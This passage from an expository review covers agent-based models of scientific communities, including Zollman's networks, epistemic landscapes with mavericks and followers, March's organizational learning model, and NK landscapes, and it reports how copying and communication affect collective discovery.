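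Zollman found that stubbornness can replace sparse communication. When agents start with extreme beliefs that are hard to shift, a fully connected community tests both treatments for longer and more often settles on the better one. Wu and O'Connor explain that combining the two remedies backfires because stubborn agents in a sparse network learn so slowly that the community seems as if it will never agree. Zollman therefore argued that a community should aim for transient diversity rather than diversity as such.

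### How far the effect reaches

Rosenstock and colleagues call the cycle's advantage in reliability over the complete network the *Zollman effect*. Zollman had thought the networks would rank the same under any settings of the model. Rosenstock and colleagues reran the model with at least 10,000 simulations for each combination of settings. They never saw the ranking reverse, but over most of the range they tried, they could not detect any difference in reliability.

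With ten agents and batches of 1,000, the effect is below two percentage points when the better treatment succeeds 51 percent of the time, and zero from 52.5 percent upward. This is because chance seldom hides a difference this large. When the better treatment succeeds 50.1 percent of the time, 46 percent of batches have fewer than 500 successes. That share falls to 25 percent at a success rate of 51 percent and to 5 percent at 52.5 percent. Agents in a complete network also pool their batches. If five of them each test the 52.5 percent treatment once, the chance that their combined success rate is below 50 percent is about one in 5,000.

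In larger communities, sparse communication improves reliability less and slows the community down much more. With 100 agents and a success rate of 0.501, the complete network finds the better treatment 99.12 percent of the time, close to the estimate of 1 − 1/99 given above, while the cycle always finds it. But the complete network takes about 20 rounds on average, and the cycle takes about 1,977. If a round took a month, the community would wait about 165 years instead of 20 months to gain less than one percentage point of reliability.

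Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that the effect appears only when the problem is hard for the community. In this model, that means the two actions have similar success rates, there are few researchers, and each collects little data per round. Each of these conditions can allow a short run of misleading data to sway the group.

The first of these conditions also limits the harm from settling on the wrong treatment. At a success rate of 0.501, the community loses one success per 1,000 patients. Suppose that, in the cycle of 100 agents, a tenth on average use the worse treatment during the 1,957 extra rounds. Once the cycle has settled, its higher reliability would take about another 22,000 rounds to make up for those losses. The calculation would change if the better treatment had benefits beyond its success rate, such as opening up new research, but the model doesn't include them.

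Rosenstock and colleagues also find it odd to recommend that researchers see less data just when good data are scarce. They prefer remedies that let everyone use all the evidence, such as researchers who keep exploring both options, or a standard for how much data a field must collect before it drops a theory. In *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks*, Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2025) compared sparse networks with several alternatives, including larger communities, stronger prior beliefs and different methods of learning. They found that reducing connections is only one way to avoid settling too early, and that greater accuracy often takes a lot of resources.

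### When researchers explore on their own

The agents in Zollman's model get stuck because they always take the action they think is best. In 2016 Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman studied agents who sometimes try the other action. In each round, an agent takes the action with the better average record with probability 1 − ε, and the other with probability ε. One action always yields 0, while the other yields 1 on average but with a standard deviation of 9, so it often looks worse than it is.

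With eight agents, the cycle earned more than the complete network when ε was low, as in the earlier model, but less when ε was high. If all eight agents wrongly favor the action that pays nothing, at least one of them still tries the better action in 34 percent of rounds when ε is 0.05, and in 97 percent when ε is 0.35. With such frequent tests, the complete network rarely stays wrong for long, and it delivers each result to all eight agents, while the cycle delivers it to three. Rosenstock and colleagues retested this model too and found that each network's advantage shrank when the better action paid more or its payoffs varied less.

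A field can therefore share its results freely if enough researchers also test ideas they don't favor. Kummerfeld and Zollman expected free-riding to keep scientists from doing enough of this on their own and suggested that funders could help.

A very small amount of exploration may offset the harm done by some kinds of agreement. Philosophers have long argued about whether people should move toward the opinion of an equally competent colleague who disagrees with them. In *The Mix Matters* (2025), Justin, Šešelja and colleagues simulated researchers who share their beliefs as well as their data. They compared agents who average their estimates after every round with agents who ignore the others' opinions and respond only to the data. In groups of 3 to 12 members, all connected to one another, the two kinds of agents had nearly identical success rates, 0.500 and 0.501.

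When the agents always used the action they thought better, those who averaged their beliefs did significantly worse. After averaging, they all held the same belief and tested the same action, so one misleading round could move the whole group. Averaging did no harm when each agent tried the other action in 0.5 percent of rounds. Even at that low rate, ten agents would run about 500 extra batches of the neglected action over the simulation's 10,000 rounds. A community with less time would need to explore more often to learn as much.

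Justin and colleagues also tried agents who switch only after the rival action has looked better for a set number of rounds. With a wait of ten rounds, agents who ignored their colleagues' opinions still did better. With a wait of 50, the difference was small: groups of ten found the better action 93.1 percent of the time if they averaged opinions and 95.7 percent if they didn't. These simulations support Kitcher's distinction between belief and work, since a group that agrees on which approach is better can still find out it was wrong, as long as some members keep working on the other one.

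### Conformity and copied choices

Researchers may also follow their colleagues because they want to fit in. A researcher who conforms may abandon a treatment that her own evidence favors, and her colleagues then never see the results she would have produced. According to Wu and O'Connor, James Weatherall and O'Connor found in 2021 that conformity generally harms learning in bandit models where all the agents belong to one group. Sina Fazelpour and Daniel Steel later divided the community into two groups whose members conform only to their own group. When the pressure to conform was mild, mixed communities learned better than uniform ones because outsiders weakened that pressure. Moderate distrust between the groups also helped by keeping both actions in use for longer, but very high distrust did harm.

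Copying can mislead a community even if nobody cares about fitting in. *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman's review of the field, illustrates this with an *information cascade*. People take turns drawing three marbles from a bag in private, then announce whether they think the bag contains more red or more blue marbles. Suppose you are fourth in line, you draw two blue and one red, and the three people before you have all said "red." The first person must have drawn at least two red marbles, which cancels your own evidence. The second person's announcement tips the balance slightly toward red, so you say "red" too. Everyone after you does the same, whatever they draw, so the group can unanimously choose the wrong color even if all the marbles its members drew, taken together, point to the right one.

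More sharing would solve this problem, because people who showed one another their marbles instead of announcing a color would reach the right answer far more often. In Zollman's bandit model, the agents already share all their data, and they fail because they stop producing new data about the better action. A field that publishes its conclusions but not its evidence risks a cascade and should share the evidence too. If a field already publishes everything but works on only one approach, it needs to change who works on what.

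### Sharing which theory one favors

The agents in most of these models revise estimates of one or two success rates. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) instead gives its agents two whole theories to compare, which are simplified versions of the phlogiston and oxygen accounts of burning. The phlogiston theory predicts that a substance gets lighter when it burns, and the oxygen theory predicts that it gets heavier. A *pluralist* agent keeps a separate set of predictions for each theory and a probability that the theory is right. A *monist* agent has only one set of predictions, which she adjusts to whatever she observes.

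In the main experiment, 24 pluralist agents first saw evidence that fit phlogiston. After 80 rounds the evidence changed to fit oxygen, but only four agents continued to see it clearly. The other 20 got very weak evidence about the change in mass and the uptake of gas. When agents told one another how strongly they favored each theory, the 20 became almost certain of oxygen. When agents didn't share this, the 20 were less certain of oxygen even at the end of the simulation, 520 rounds after the change. When agents shared only each theory's predictions, the 20 made slightly better forecasts but moved toward oxygen even more slowly than when agents didn't communicate.

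In a second experiment, two groups of eight agents observed different parts of the same world, in which oxygen was the better theory. One group could observe only the uptake of gas, which both theories predict, and the other could observe only the change in mass. When the groups shared only their predictions, the gas observers favored phlogiston and the mass observers favored oxygen. When they also shared their opinions of the theories, both groups favored oxygen.

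The agents here do better when they adopt one another's opinions, but this doesn't contradict the earlier findings about averaging. The four well-informed agents in the main experiment were right, so spreading their opinion could only help. If an unlucky run or a bad stain had misled them, the error would have spread just as well. The trap in Zollman's model also can't occur here, because the agents don't choose their experiments and evidence about both theories keeps arriving whatever they believe. The results show that agents can agree about what a theory predicts and still disagree about whether to accept it, which a model with monist agents cannot represent. Hallgren and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't establish that pluralism improves discovery.

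### Which kind of diversity costs least

Many things preserve diversity in these models, and some are bad for science in other ways. Wu and O'Connor list sparse communication, stubbornness, confirmation bias, distrust between groups, companies that keep their research secret, and even prejudice. In models by Wu, a group whose results the others ignore can learn more reliably than it would in a fair community. The others see less data, so they test both options for longer, and the ignored group learns from everybody's results. Only the group treated unjustly benefits, and it may get no credit for being right.

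All of these mechanisms continue to delay agreement after the community has tested its options enough. Mild confirmation bias, which makes researchers more likely to engage with evidence that fits their beliefs, improves a group's chances of finding the better option, but strong confirmation bias splits the group into camps that never agree. Outsiders can also exploit a long disagreement. Wu and O'Connor cite tobacco companies that funded research on asbestos to create doubt about whether smoking was a main cause of lung disease.

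Wu and O'Connor therefore prefer to organize exploration directly. The best strategies for a single decision maker in a bandit problem use the leading option most of the time and occasionally test the others. A community could do the same with full communication and no disagreement, either by having every scientist spend a little time on less promising ideas or by having a few laboratories work on them all the time. The second arrangement suits fields where changing equipment and retraining people is expensive. A funder could create it by giving most of its money to the leading approaches and reserving a smaller share for the others.

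This also has drawbacks. The scientists who take on the less promising work are less likely to make a discovery and get credit for it. Wu and O'Connor therefore think that a fair system might have to compensate them, and that their laboratories may need long-term grants. Somebody also has to know what everyone is working on. When experts disagree about which approach is leading, the funder can't simply copy the strategy of a single decision maker, who always knows which option has the best record so far.

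Wu and O'Connor do see a use for limiting communication temporarily. The four teams that produced images of a black hole for the Event Horizon Telescope worked in isolation, using different methods, and then met to compare results. Because the images were similar, the teams could be more confident that they hadn't copied one another's mistakes. All four were studying the same object, so the isolation protected them against shared errors but didn't preserve a rival theory. The isolation also had a fixed end, after which everyone could see all the evidence.

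## Simulated landscapes: followers, mavericks and explorers

The researchers in Zollman's networks know that there are two treatments and only have to find out which is better. In many fields nobody could list all the options, and researchers discover new ones by changing something about their current work. Weisberg and Muldoon built their 2009 landscape model for this kind of research. In one of their examples, from synthetic biology, one group of chemists made new building blocks for DNA, another put them into a strand, and a third studied them on a computer.

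### Two hills on a plain

A landscape represents one research topic, about as broad as the subject of a specialized conference. Each point, or *patch*, is an approach, which combines a research question, instruments, methods of analysis and background theories. Similar approaches lie close together. The height of a patch is the significance of what researchers would learn by taking that approach. Significance matters because true findings are easy to come by and most interest nobody. Weisberg and Muldoon assume that everyone in the field would judge significance in nearly the same way.

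Their map is a grid of 101 by 101 patches with opposite edges joined. Two smooth hills, one slightly higher than the other, rise from a plain of height zero. The scientists start at random places on the plain and can't see the hills from a distance. When they visit a patch, they learn its height without effort or error. Each visit also leaves a record, like a publication, that scientists on the eight surrounding patches can read.

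Weisberg and Muldoon compare three kinds of scientist. *Controls* pay no attention to anybody else. In each cycle of the simulation, a control follows these steps:

1. Move forward one patch.
2. If the new patch is higher than the last one, move forward again.
3. If it is equally high, there is a 2 percent chance of moving one patch in a random direction. Otherwise, stay there until the next cycle.
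4. If it is lower, go back and choose a new direction at random.

*Followers* prefer approaches that somebody has already tried:

1. Look at the neighboring patches that already have visitors' marks. If any of them is higher than the current patch, move to the highest.
2. Otherwise, move to an unvisited neighboring patch at random, or stop if there is none.

*Mavericks* avoid approaches that somebody has already tried:

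1. If the current patch is lower than the previous one, go back and choose a new direction at random.
2. Otherwise, move to an unvisited neighboring patch at random.
3. If there is none, move to a higher neighboring patch, or stop if there is none.

### What the first simulations seemed to show

Weisberg and Muldoon measured a community's success by how long it took to find both peaks, what share of the patches on the hills it visited, and how many patches it visited anywhere on the map. They call the second measure *epistemic progress*.

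Ten controls found both peaks in 95 of 100 runs, but the median time was 2,553 cycles, or seven years if a cycle is a day. Ten followers never found both peaks, and even 200 followers found both in only 12 percent of runs. Ten mavericks found both in 99 percent of runs and took 80 cycles on average. Four hundred mavericks visited 90 percent of the patches on the hills within 200 cycles, while 400 controls visited 24 percent in 500 cycles and 400 followers visited 17 percent in 1,000.

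Weisberg and Muldoon then mixed the two social types. When they added ten mavericks to 100 followers, epistemic progress after 500 cycles rose from 7 to 15 percent. With 400 followers, it rose from 17 to 28 percent. They argued that the mavericks must have stimulated the followers, because the gain was larger with more followers (11 percentage points instead of 8). But ten mavericks alone covered 12 percent of the hills in the same time, so they could have produced either gain without any effect on the followers.

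The results also seem to support a community made up entirely of mavericks. Weisberg and Muldoon preferred many followers and a few mavericks because they considered mavericks more expensive. Followers can borrow techniques and equipment from their neighbors, while mavericks have to do more for themselves. The model doesn't include costs, but ten mavericks covered more of the hills than 100 followers did. For communities of this size, a maverick would therefore have to cost more than ten times as much as a follower before an all-follower community gave better value.

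### Two programming errors

Such a wide gap should perhaps have raised suspicion. In *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015) examined the original program and found that neither the followers nor the controls obeyed the published rules.

The error in the followers' rule was a single symbol. Under the published rule, a follower moves to a visited patch only if it is higher than her current one, but the program also moved her there if it was equally high. Suppose a follower starts alone on the plain. Nobody has visited the patches around her, so she steps onto one at random. The only visited patch beside her is now the one she just left, which is equally high, so she goes back to it. She spends the rest of the simulation stepping back and forth between two worthless approaches.

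Most followers therefore never left their starting point, and only those who began next to a hill could climb it. This also explains why the few communities of followers that found both peaks in the original results took only 56 cycles on average.

The controls had a different fault. On level ground, the program made them stand still 98 percent of the time and otherwise take one step in a random direction. To show how much this slowed them down, Alexander and colleagues simulated two very simple strategies with ten agents each. Agents who wandered at random across the plain and climbed any hill they met took 249 steps on average to find both peaks, while agents who walked in straight lines and ignored the hills took 1,855. The original controls had taken 6,075 cycles on average in the runs where they succeeded.

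With both rules corrected, mavericks no longer did best. The table shows the results of Alexander and colleagues for communities of 100.

| Strategy | Median steps to find both peaks | Share of the hills visited after 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Followers | 52 | 23% |
| Mavericks | 54 | 37% |
| Controls | 41 | 67% |
| Flocking swarm | 57 | 81% |
| Repulsing swarm | 37 | 86% |

Followers now find the peaks as quickly as mavericks but still cover less ground. Controls, who ignore everyone else, do better than both on both measures. The mavericks do worse here than in the original simulations, even though Alexander and colleagues reported errors only in the other two rules. In the original simulations, 100 mavericks covered 55 percent of the hills in 200 cycles, which is still less than the controls cover here.

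The last two rows of the table describe a strategy that Alexander and colleagues adapted from models of fish and birds. A swarm scientist turns away from any colleague who gets too close. In a *flocking swarm*, she otherwise matches the direction of the colleagues around her, as researchers do when they take up a trend without copying one another's projects. In a *repulsing swarm*, she only turns away. A swarm scientist on a hill also has a small chance at each step of guessing which way the peak lies.

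The swarms show that a community can search very well when everybody follows the same rule. They are less useful for ranking the strategies, because the other scientists stop when they reach a peak while swarm scientists keep moving. For this reason, Alexander and colleagues warn against comparing how much of the hills each strategy covered. They consider it fair to compare the time taken to find both peaks, and by that measure the repulsing swarm was only slightly faster than the controls.

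### Did the mavericks help the followers?

Alexander and colleagues also tested the claim that mavericks stimulate followers, by counting each group's discoveries separately. Alone, 100 corrected followers visited 23 percent of the patches on the hills in 1,000 steps. With 50 mavericks present, the followers visited 21 percent. The mixed community still covered more ground than the followers alone, because the mavericks added their own discoveries. Fifty mavericks covered 19 percent of the hills alongside 100 followers, but only 12 percent alongside 400. In the original simulations, mavericks may have freed some followers from their loops, but followers who obeyed the published rule did not need this help.

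The critique depends on a distinction between two kinds of division of labor. Scientists may work on different approaches, which Alexander and colleagues call *epistemic coordination*, or they may use different rules to choose their approaches, which they call *cognitive diversity*. Kitcher's prize-seekers have epistemic coordination without cognitive diversity, since they spread out across approaches even though they all compare their chances of credit in the same way. Weisberg and Muldoon claimed that cognitive diversity brings a benefit of its own. Alexander and colleagues conclude that the simulations give no reason to believe this, but they don't rule out other reasons.

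### Landscapes on which copying fails

Two smooth hills make searching easy, because every step upward brings a scientist closer to a peak. Alexander and colleagues therefore turned to NK landscapes, on which the value of each choice depends on several other choices. Each of their agents holds a set of yes-or-no beliefs about theories and laboratory techniques. In each round, the agent reverses one belief at random and keeps the change only if it makes the whole set more valuable. In half of the simulations, whenever one agent finds an improvement, all the others copy it.

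In the first set of landscapes, the values of similar sets of beliefs were largely unrelated, and copying made almost no difference to how good a set of beliefs the agents ended up with. Alexander and colleagues slightly overstate this result when they say copying made no difference, since their averages differ by up to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, usually in favor of copying. In the second set, a belief was more valuable when more of the beliefs related to it took the same value, and copying helped greatly. With copying, agents with 96 beliefs, each linked to eight others, needed an average of 253 steps instead of 995 and reached a slightly higher value.

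Copying can fail because an improvement may depend on what else a scientist is doing. A new method of analysis might suit one laboratory's instruments and be useless with another's. The two-hill map leaves this problem out, since each patch is equally good for every scientist. Alexander and colleagues add that we usually don't know the shape of a real landscape, so we can't tell in advance whether researchers should copy one another.

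They also point out that mavericks would do badly if scientists sometimes misjudged a patch. If someone visited a peak and wrongly reported that nothing was there, mavericks would avoid it. Palmer's mistaken report on stomach bacteria is an example, since the field needed someone to repeat work that had apparently failed.

### Explorers and extractors

Thoma (2015) argues in *The epistemic division of labor revisited* that the original model failed to show a benefit from mixing strategies because some of its assumptions were implausible. The earlier draft, *Explorers, Extractors, and the Benefits of Diversity in Science* (Thoma 2013), reports detailed results and explains that followers in the original model spend much of their time on patches others have already visited, even though a second visit gains the community nothing. Real scientists can read the first group's paper, so they have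 little reason to produce the same result again.

Thoma therefore made all her agents avoid duplication if they could, and let them differ in how close they stay to others' work. An *extractor* moves to the unvisited patch nearest to the most significant discovery that others have made within its range. An *explorer* moves to the unvisited patch farthest from everything others have visited within its range. Where nobody else has been, explorers move uphill and extractors move to random unvisited patches. Thoma measured success by the share of the landscape's total significance that a community discovered, so higher patches counted for more.

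The results depended on how far agents could see and move. When they were limited to neighboring patches, communities of 40 explorers did best for most of the simulation. After 150 rounds they had discovered 67 percent of the total significance, compared with 60 percent for an even mix and 30 percent for extractors alone. When agents could see and move up to ten patches away, mixed communities did best:

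| Rounds | Explorers only | 40% explorers, 60% extractors | Extractors only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20% | 42% | 25% |
| 100 | 39% | 77% | 64% |
| 150 | 58% | 93% | 85% |

Thoma explains that explorers find the hills first, and extractors then work through the patches around each discovery. Without extractors, explorers tend to leave a hill before they have finished with it. Extractors alone take longer to find the hills, and their results vary more from run to run. When agents can move only to neighboring patches, explorers' trails can block extractors. An extractor prefers not to step on a visited patch, so a long trail can trap her on the plain unless she has enough range to jump over it.

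Mixing therefore helps only if scientists can adopt approaches somewhat different from their current ones and know about work of that kind. Thoma thinks most fields meet this condition. If a round is a month, agents confined to neighboring patches would be unaware of work they could be doing two months later. The fencing may also be specific to two-dimensional maps. Real approaches differ in many more than two respects, which would give scientists more ways around a trail.

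Too much range also slowed discovery. When agents could see and reach the whole map, extractors gathered around the best peak discovered so far and left the other hill unfinished. After 300 rounds, the best mix had discovered only 79 percent of the total significance, compared with nearly all of it at a range of ten. In Zollman's model, seeing too much leads researchers to drop a good treatment after unlucky results. Here the information is accurate, but the extractors neglect one good area because they have found a better one.

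The mixed community is good for science, but its explorers do worse than its extractors. With a range of ten, extractors made more significant discoveries per move than explorers at every point Thoma recorded. If scientists care only about significance, nobody will want to explore. Thoma suggests that extra credit for novelty could make up the difference, much as a larger prize moved Kitcher's prize-seekers to the neglected approach.

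Thoma's results are also hard to turn into a quota. With ranges between three and ten, the best share of explorers was between 20 and 50 percent from round 100 to round 200, but it varied from 20 to 80 percent over the whole simulation. Several mixes usually did about equally well. Extractors' success also depends on how smooth the hills are, because working next to a good discovery helps only if similar approaches have similar value.

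### A replication

Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2018), in *Epistemic Landscapes Reloaded*, rewrote Weisberg and Muldoon's model in another programming language to rule out a fault in NetLogo, the original software, as the source of its results. When they programmed the followers' rule as Weisberg and Muldoon had, they got similar results. Mavericks did best by a wide margin, followers did worst, and adding a few mavericks to a community of followers greatly increased its progress.

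A successful replication of this kind shows that the software worked properly, not that the rule made sense, since the new program sent followers back and forth between two patches just as the old one had. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto noticed this problem too, and tried two fixes. In the first, followers moved only to visited patches higher than their own, as in the published rule, which made them around ten times as efficient. In the second, followers could still move to visited patches of equal height, but never to one they had visited themselves, which made them around 15 times as efficient.

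In the replication, both kinds of repaired follower did better than the controls, whereas Alexander and colleagues found that working alone was better than learning from others. Their controls no longer stood still, while those in the replication performed much like the slow controls in the original model. Whether social or solitary scientists did better therefore depended on which group had been repaired.

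Mavericks remained ahead of followers who obeyed the published rule, and communities with more mavericks still made more progress. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto also think that mavericks open up paths for followers. But they measured the progress of whole communities, which would rise even if the mavericks made all the additional discoveries themselves. The separate counts by Alexander and colleagues are better evidence on whether mavericks help followers. The type of follower mattered most in communities with at most about 15 percent mavericks, the kind Weisberg and Muldoon recommended.

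### What survives

A community of followers covers more of the hills when mavericks join it, whichever version of the followers' rule is used. This is a modest finding, since adding people of almost any kind would help. The stronger claim, that mavericks make the followers themselves more productive, held only while a programming error kept the followers in place. Thoma's extractors do benefit from explorers, but they use a different rule and need enough range to reach what the explorers find.

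Pöyhönen's *Value of cognitive diversity in science* (2016) extended the model to more difficult topics and found that cognitive diversity and learning from others help only when the community's problems are hard enough. Rosenstock and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about restricting communication in Zollman's networks, where problems are hard because the evidence is weak. On a landscape, problems are hard because of local optima. A scientist who only climbs will stop at the first one she reaches, because no small change improves her approach even though better ones exist elsewhere.

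This seems to conflict with the finding that copying hardly helps on the most irregular NK landscapes. Pöyhönen thinks those simulations model a different problem. Alexander and colleagues use the landscape to model a search for the best set of beliefs, so an agent succeeds by reaching a high point. Pöyhönen uses it to map complementary approaches to one topic. The highest point is the approach that is currently most productive, but if everybody took that approach, the community would neglect all the other useful work.

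For the same reason, Pöyhönen objects to judging a community by how quickly it finds the peaks. The share of the hills visited is a better measure of how well scientists spread out, but it ignores height. Suppose one community visits 100 patches of height 0.05 and another visits 20 patches of height 0.7. By that measure, the first has made five times as much epistemic progress, even though the second has discovered almost three times as much significance. On a map with many low hills, a community could score well by exploring them thoroughly, even if it found little of significance. Thoma's measure avoids this problem because it adds up the heights.

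All three measures assume that each patch has one correct height. The preprint *Can Scientific Communities Profit from Evaluative Diversity* observes that in models of this kind, scientists with the same evidence agree about how valuable each approach is. When researchers disagree about which results matter, an explorer may find what she considers a peak but fail to convince any extractor to join her.

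## Search when choices depend on one another

Scientists on a simulated landscape learn from one another's publications. People in a laboratory or company also learn from training, handbooks and customary practices, which earlier colleagues shaped. March (1991) modeled this exchange between an organization and its members in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*. He found that when members learn quickly, the organization may end up knowing less.

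### Slow learners and newcomers

In March's model, reality consists of the right answers to 30 yes-or-no questions. Each of 50 members starts with a random belief about every question: yes, no or no opinion. The organization also has a *code*, its official list of answers, which is blank at first. Two things then happen in every period:

1. Wherever a member's belief differs from an answer in the code, she adopts the official answer with a fixed probability, the *socialization rate*.
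2. The organization looks at the members who have more right answers than the code and may revise the code to match the majority view among them.

Members never observe reality or learn directly from one another, so they can improve only through the code. An organized group can learn even where isolated individuals cannot, which *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, a later extension of the model, calls one of March's most important insights. The model doesn't explain how the organization recognizes its better-informed members, which in practice may be the hardest part.

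Eventually every member agrees with the code on every question, whether or not the code is right, and beliefs stop changing. March ran 80 simulations for each setting. Final knowledge was by far the highest when members learned slowly from the code and the organization learned quickly from its members.

Fast learners gain at first, because the code is usually more accurate than they are. But the organization can improve the code only by learning from people who disagree with the code. At a socialization rate of 0.9, someone who disagrees with the code on a question has a 1 in 100,000 chance of still disagreeing after five periods. At a rate of 0.1, the chance is 59 percent, so the organization has much more time to discover that the person was right.

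A mix of fast and slow learners ended up with more knowledge than a uniform group with the same average learning rate. Before the group reached agreement, the fast learners got most of the benefit of variety, even though the slow learners contributed most of it. Nobody has a reason to learn slowly while others learn fast, just as Thoma's scientists had no reason to explore.

Turnover can partly replace slow learning. March let each member leave with some probability each period and replaced those who left with newcomers whose beliefs were random. After 20 periods, moderate turnover had improved the code if members learned quickly but made it worse if they learned slowly, because the organization then made too little use of what its members knew. Newcomers know less on average than the people they replace, but some of their beliefs differ from the code and happen to be right. An organization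 that hires only people who already agree with its code loses much of this benefit.

Turnover matters more when the world changes. March gave each right answer a 2 percent chance of reversing in every period, so about half of them would change at least once within 35 periods. Without turnover, the code's accuracy rose for a while and then fell until it was no better than guessing. Once the members all agreed, they had no way to learn that an answer had changed. When each member had a 10 percent chance of being replaced in every period, the code stayed moderately accurate.

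### Building a landscape by hand

On the NK landscapes that Alexander and colleagues used, the value of each choice depends on other choices, whereas in March's model a right answer is worth the same whatever the other answers are. Biologists first used NK landscapes to model genes whose effects depend on other genes. *NK Fitness Landscapes* (Altenberg, 1996) explains that modelers can adjust how rugged these landscapes are.

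A team makes N yes-or-no choices, and the value of each depends on K of the others. The value of the whole approach is the average of the contributions,

f = (φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φN) / N,

where φᵢ is the contribution of choice i. Modelers draw the contributions at random between 0 and 1. If K is 0, each choice needs two numbers, one for each option. If K is 2, it needs eight, one for each combination of itself and the two choices it depends on.

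Suppose a team must decide whether to adopt a new instrument, a new way of preparing samples and a new method of analysis. In the table, 1 means the new option and 0 the old one, so 110 stands for a new instrument and new sample preparation with the old analysis. The contributions are invented for illustration.

| Approach | Contributions, K = 0 | Value | Contributions, K = 2 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
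| 000 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.7, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.9, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.40 |
| 010 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.37 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.7 | 0.50 |
| 001 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.43 | 0.4, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.30 |
| 110 | 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.57 | 0.9, 0.4, 0.8 | 0.70 |
| 101 | 0.9, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.63 | 0.3, 0.8, 0.4 | 0.50 |
| 011 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.1, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.40 |
| 111 | 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.8, 0.9, 0.7 | 0.80 |

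When K is 0, each new option is better than the old one whatever else the team chooses, so a team that changes one thing at a time and keeps the improvements will always reach 111.

When K is 2, a team at 000 is stuck at a local optimum. Changing any one choice lowers the value from 0.60 to 0.50 or less, although changing all three would raise it to 0.80. If a team starts from a random approach, tries single changes in random order and keeps the first improvement, it ends up at 000 about 31 percent of the time.

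If every contribution depends on every choice, an approach has a probability of 1/(N + 1) of being a local optimum, meaning that it is better than all N of its neighbors. On average, there are two local optima with three choices and nearly 50,000 with 20.

Daniel Levinthal brought these landscapes into organization theory in 1997 with *Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes*. He showed that an organization's form at its founding can have a lasting effect because it influences which peak the organization finds.

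Levinthal also considered *long jumps*, in which an organization tries a completely different combination of choices. Stuart Kauffman and Simon Levin had already studied such jumps in biology in *Towards a general theory of adaptive walks on rugged landscapes*. In the example, no single change helps a team at 000, but if the team tries one of the other seven approaches at random, it has a two in seven chance of finding something better.

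But long jumps soon become less productive. If a team has tried t random approaches and kept the best, the next one has only a 1/(t + 1) chance of beating it. The first hundred tries produce about five records, and the next nine hundred only about two more. A team with a poor approach may therefore benefit from starting over, but a team that already has a good one will rarely find a better one that way.

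### Why copying helps early and hurts later

In 2007 David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated a network of 100 agents searching an NK landscape. In each round, an agent copies the best approach among the agents connected to it, if that approach is better than its own. Otherwise it changes one of its choices at random and keeps the change if it helps.

In an *efficient* network, information reaches everybody in a few steps. Lazer and Friedman found that on rugged landscapes, the most efficient network, in which everyone sees everyone else, did best early on, but inefficient networks, such as a long line of agents, did best in the end. On a landscape with a single peak, everybody reaches the peak eventually, so the network affects only how quickly they get there.

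Two teams on the K = 2 landscape show why. One is at 000, which is worth 0.60, and the other is at 101, which is worth 0.50. If the second team copies the first, their average rises at once from 0.55 to 0.60, but both are then stuck. If the second team works alone, it will move to 111 as soon as it tries changing its second choice. The first team can then copy it, which leaves both with 0.80.

The Zollman effect depends on misleading evidence, but here the approach that everybody copies is better than the ones they abandon. Copying it still cuts them off from higher peaks that they could have reached from their old approaches. Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, found the same trade-off when they kept the network's density fixed and varied how often agents copied their neighbors.

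In *Copy or collaborate?* (2025), agents can copy one another or combine their different perspectives to find approaches that neither would have found alone. Groups that only copied often did worse than individuals working independently, and the best network depended on how much the agents copied and collaborated. This makes it hard to recommend a network without knowing how researchers interact.

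### Tests with people

Winter Mason, Andy Jones and Robert Goldstone tested these ideas in 2008. Their participants guessed numbers, received scores from a hidden function, and could see the guesses and scores of the people they were connected to. Networks with tightly knit local groups did better on problems that needed broad exploration, while those with more long-range connections did better on problems that needed less exploration. These results agree fairly well with Lazer and Friedman's simulations.

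Mason and Duncan Watts got a different result in *Collaborative learning in networks* (2012). They ran 256 experiments on the web, each with 16 people. Groups that shared information did better on average than people who explored independently, because good solutions spread. Efficient networks also did better than inefficient ones, even though Mason and Watts had chosen a problem whose features should have favored the inefficient ones.

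They attribute this to how individuals decided between exploring and exploiting. The network, strategic considerations, and how much better the best solution was than the others all influenced these decisions. People can ignore a neighbor's success and try something new, which the agents in Lazer and Friedman's model never do while a neighbor has a better solution. Kummerfeld and Zollman had similarly found that dense networks lose their disadvantage when agents sometimes try the action they think is worse.

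Other experiments again suggest an advantage for inefficient networks. In *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, Brackbill and Centola (2020) randomly assigned participants in a data science competition to a team with an efficient or an inefficient network, and gave both teams the same problem. Brackbill's dissertation, *The Network Structure of Collective Innovation*, reports that less efficient networks improved performance on complex problems. Finding a good statistical model may be closer to research than guessing a number, so this result deserves some weight.

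Daniel Barkoczi and Mirta Galesic offered a way to reconcile such findings in 2016. In their simulations, inefficient networks did better when agents copied their most successful contact, and efficient networks did better when agents copied the most common solution among their contacts. When agents copy the most successful contact, everyone in a dense network can adopt a single discovery almost immediately. When they copy the most common solution, a solution has to become common locally before it spreads, so agents have longer to find alternatives even in a dense network.

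This explanation shows that the two results can both be right, but it doesn't show that Barkoczi and Galesic's rules account for the experiments with people. The participants may have differed in how much they explored as well as in whom they copied.

The effect of a network also depends on whether people are looking for information or solutions. In *Facts and Figuring*, Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015) studied networks of 16 people who had to gather information and propose solutions. In densely clustered networks, people gathered more diverse information but came up with less diverse theories. A laboratory might therefore benefit from close contact while people collect evidence and more independence while they interpret it.

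### Problems that researchers can split

A large problem is much easier to solve if it is *decomposable*, meaning that it separates into parts that don't affect one another. Twenty yes-or-no choices allow 1,048,576 combinations. If they split into two independent sets of ten, one group can search the 1,024 combinations in the first set while another searches the 1,024 in the second, and the groups can then combine their best answers.

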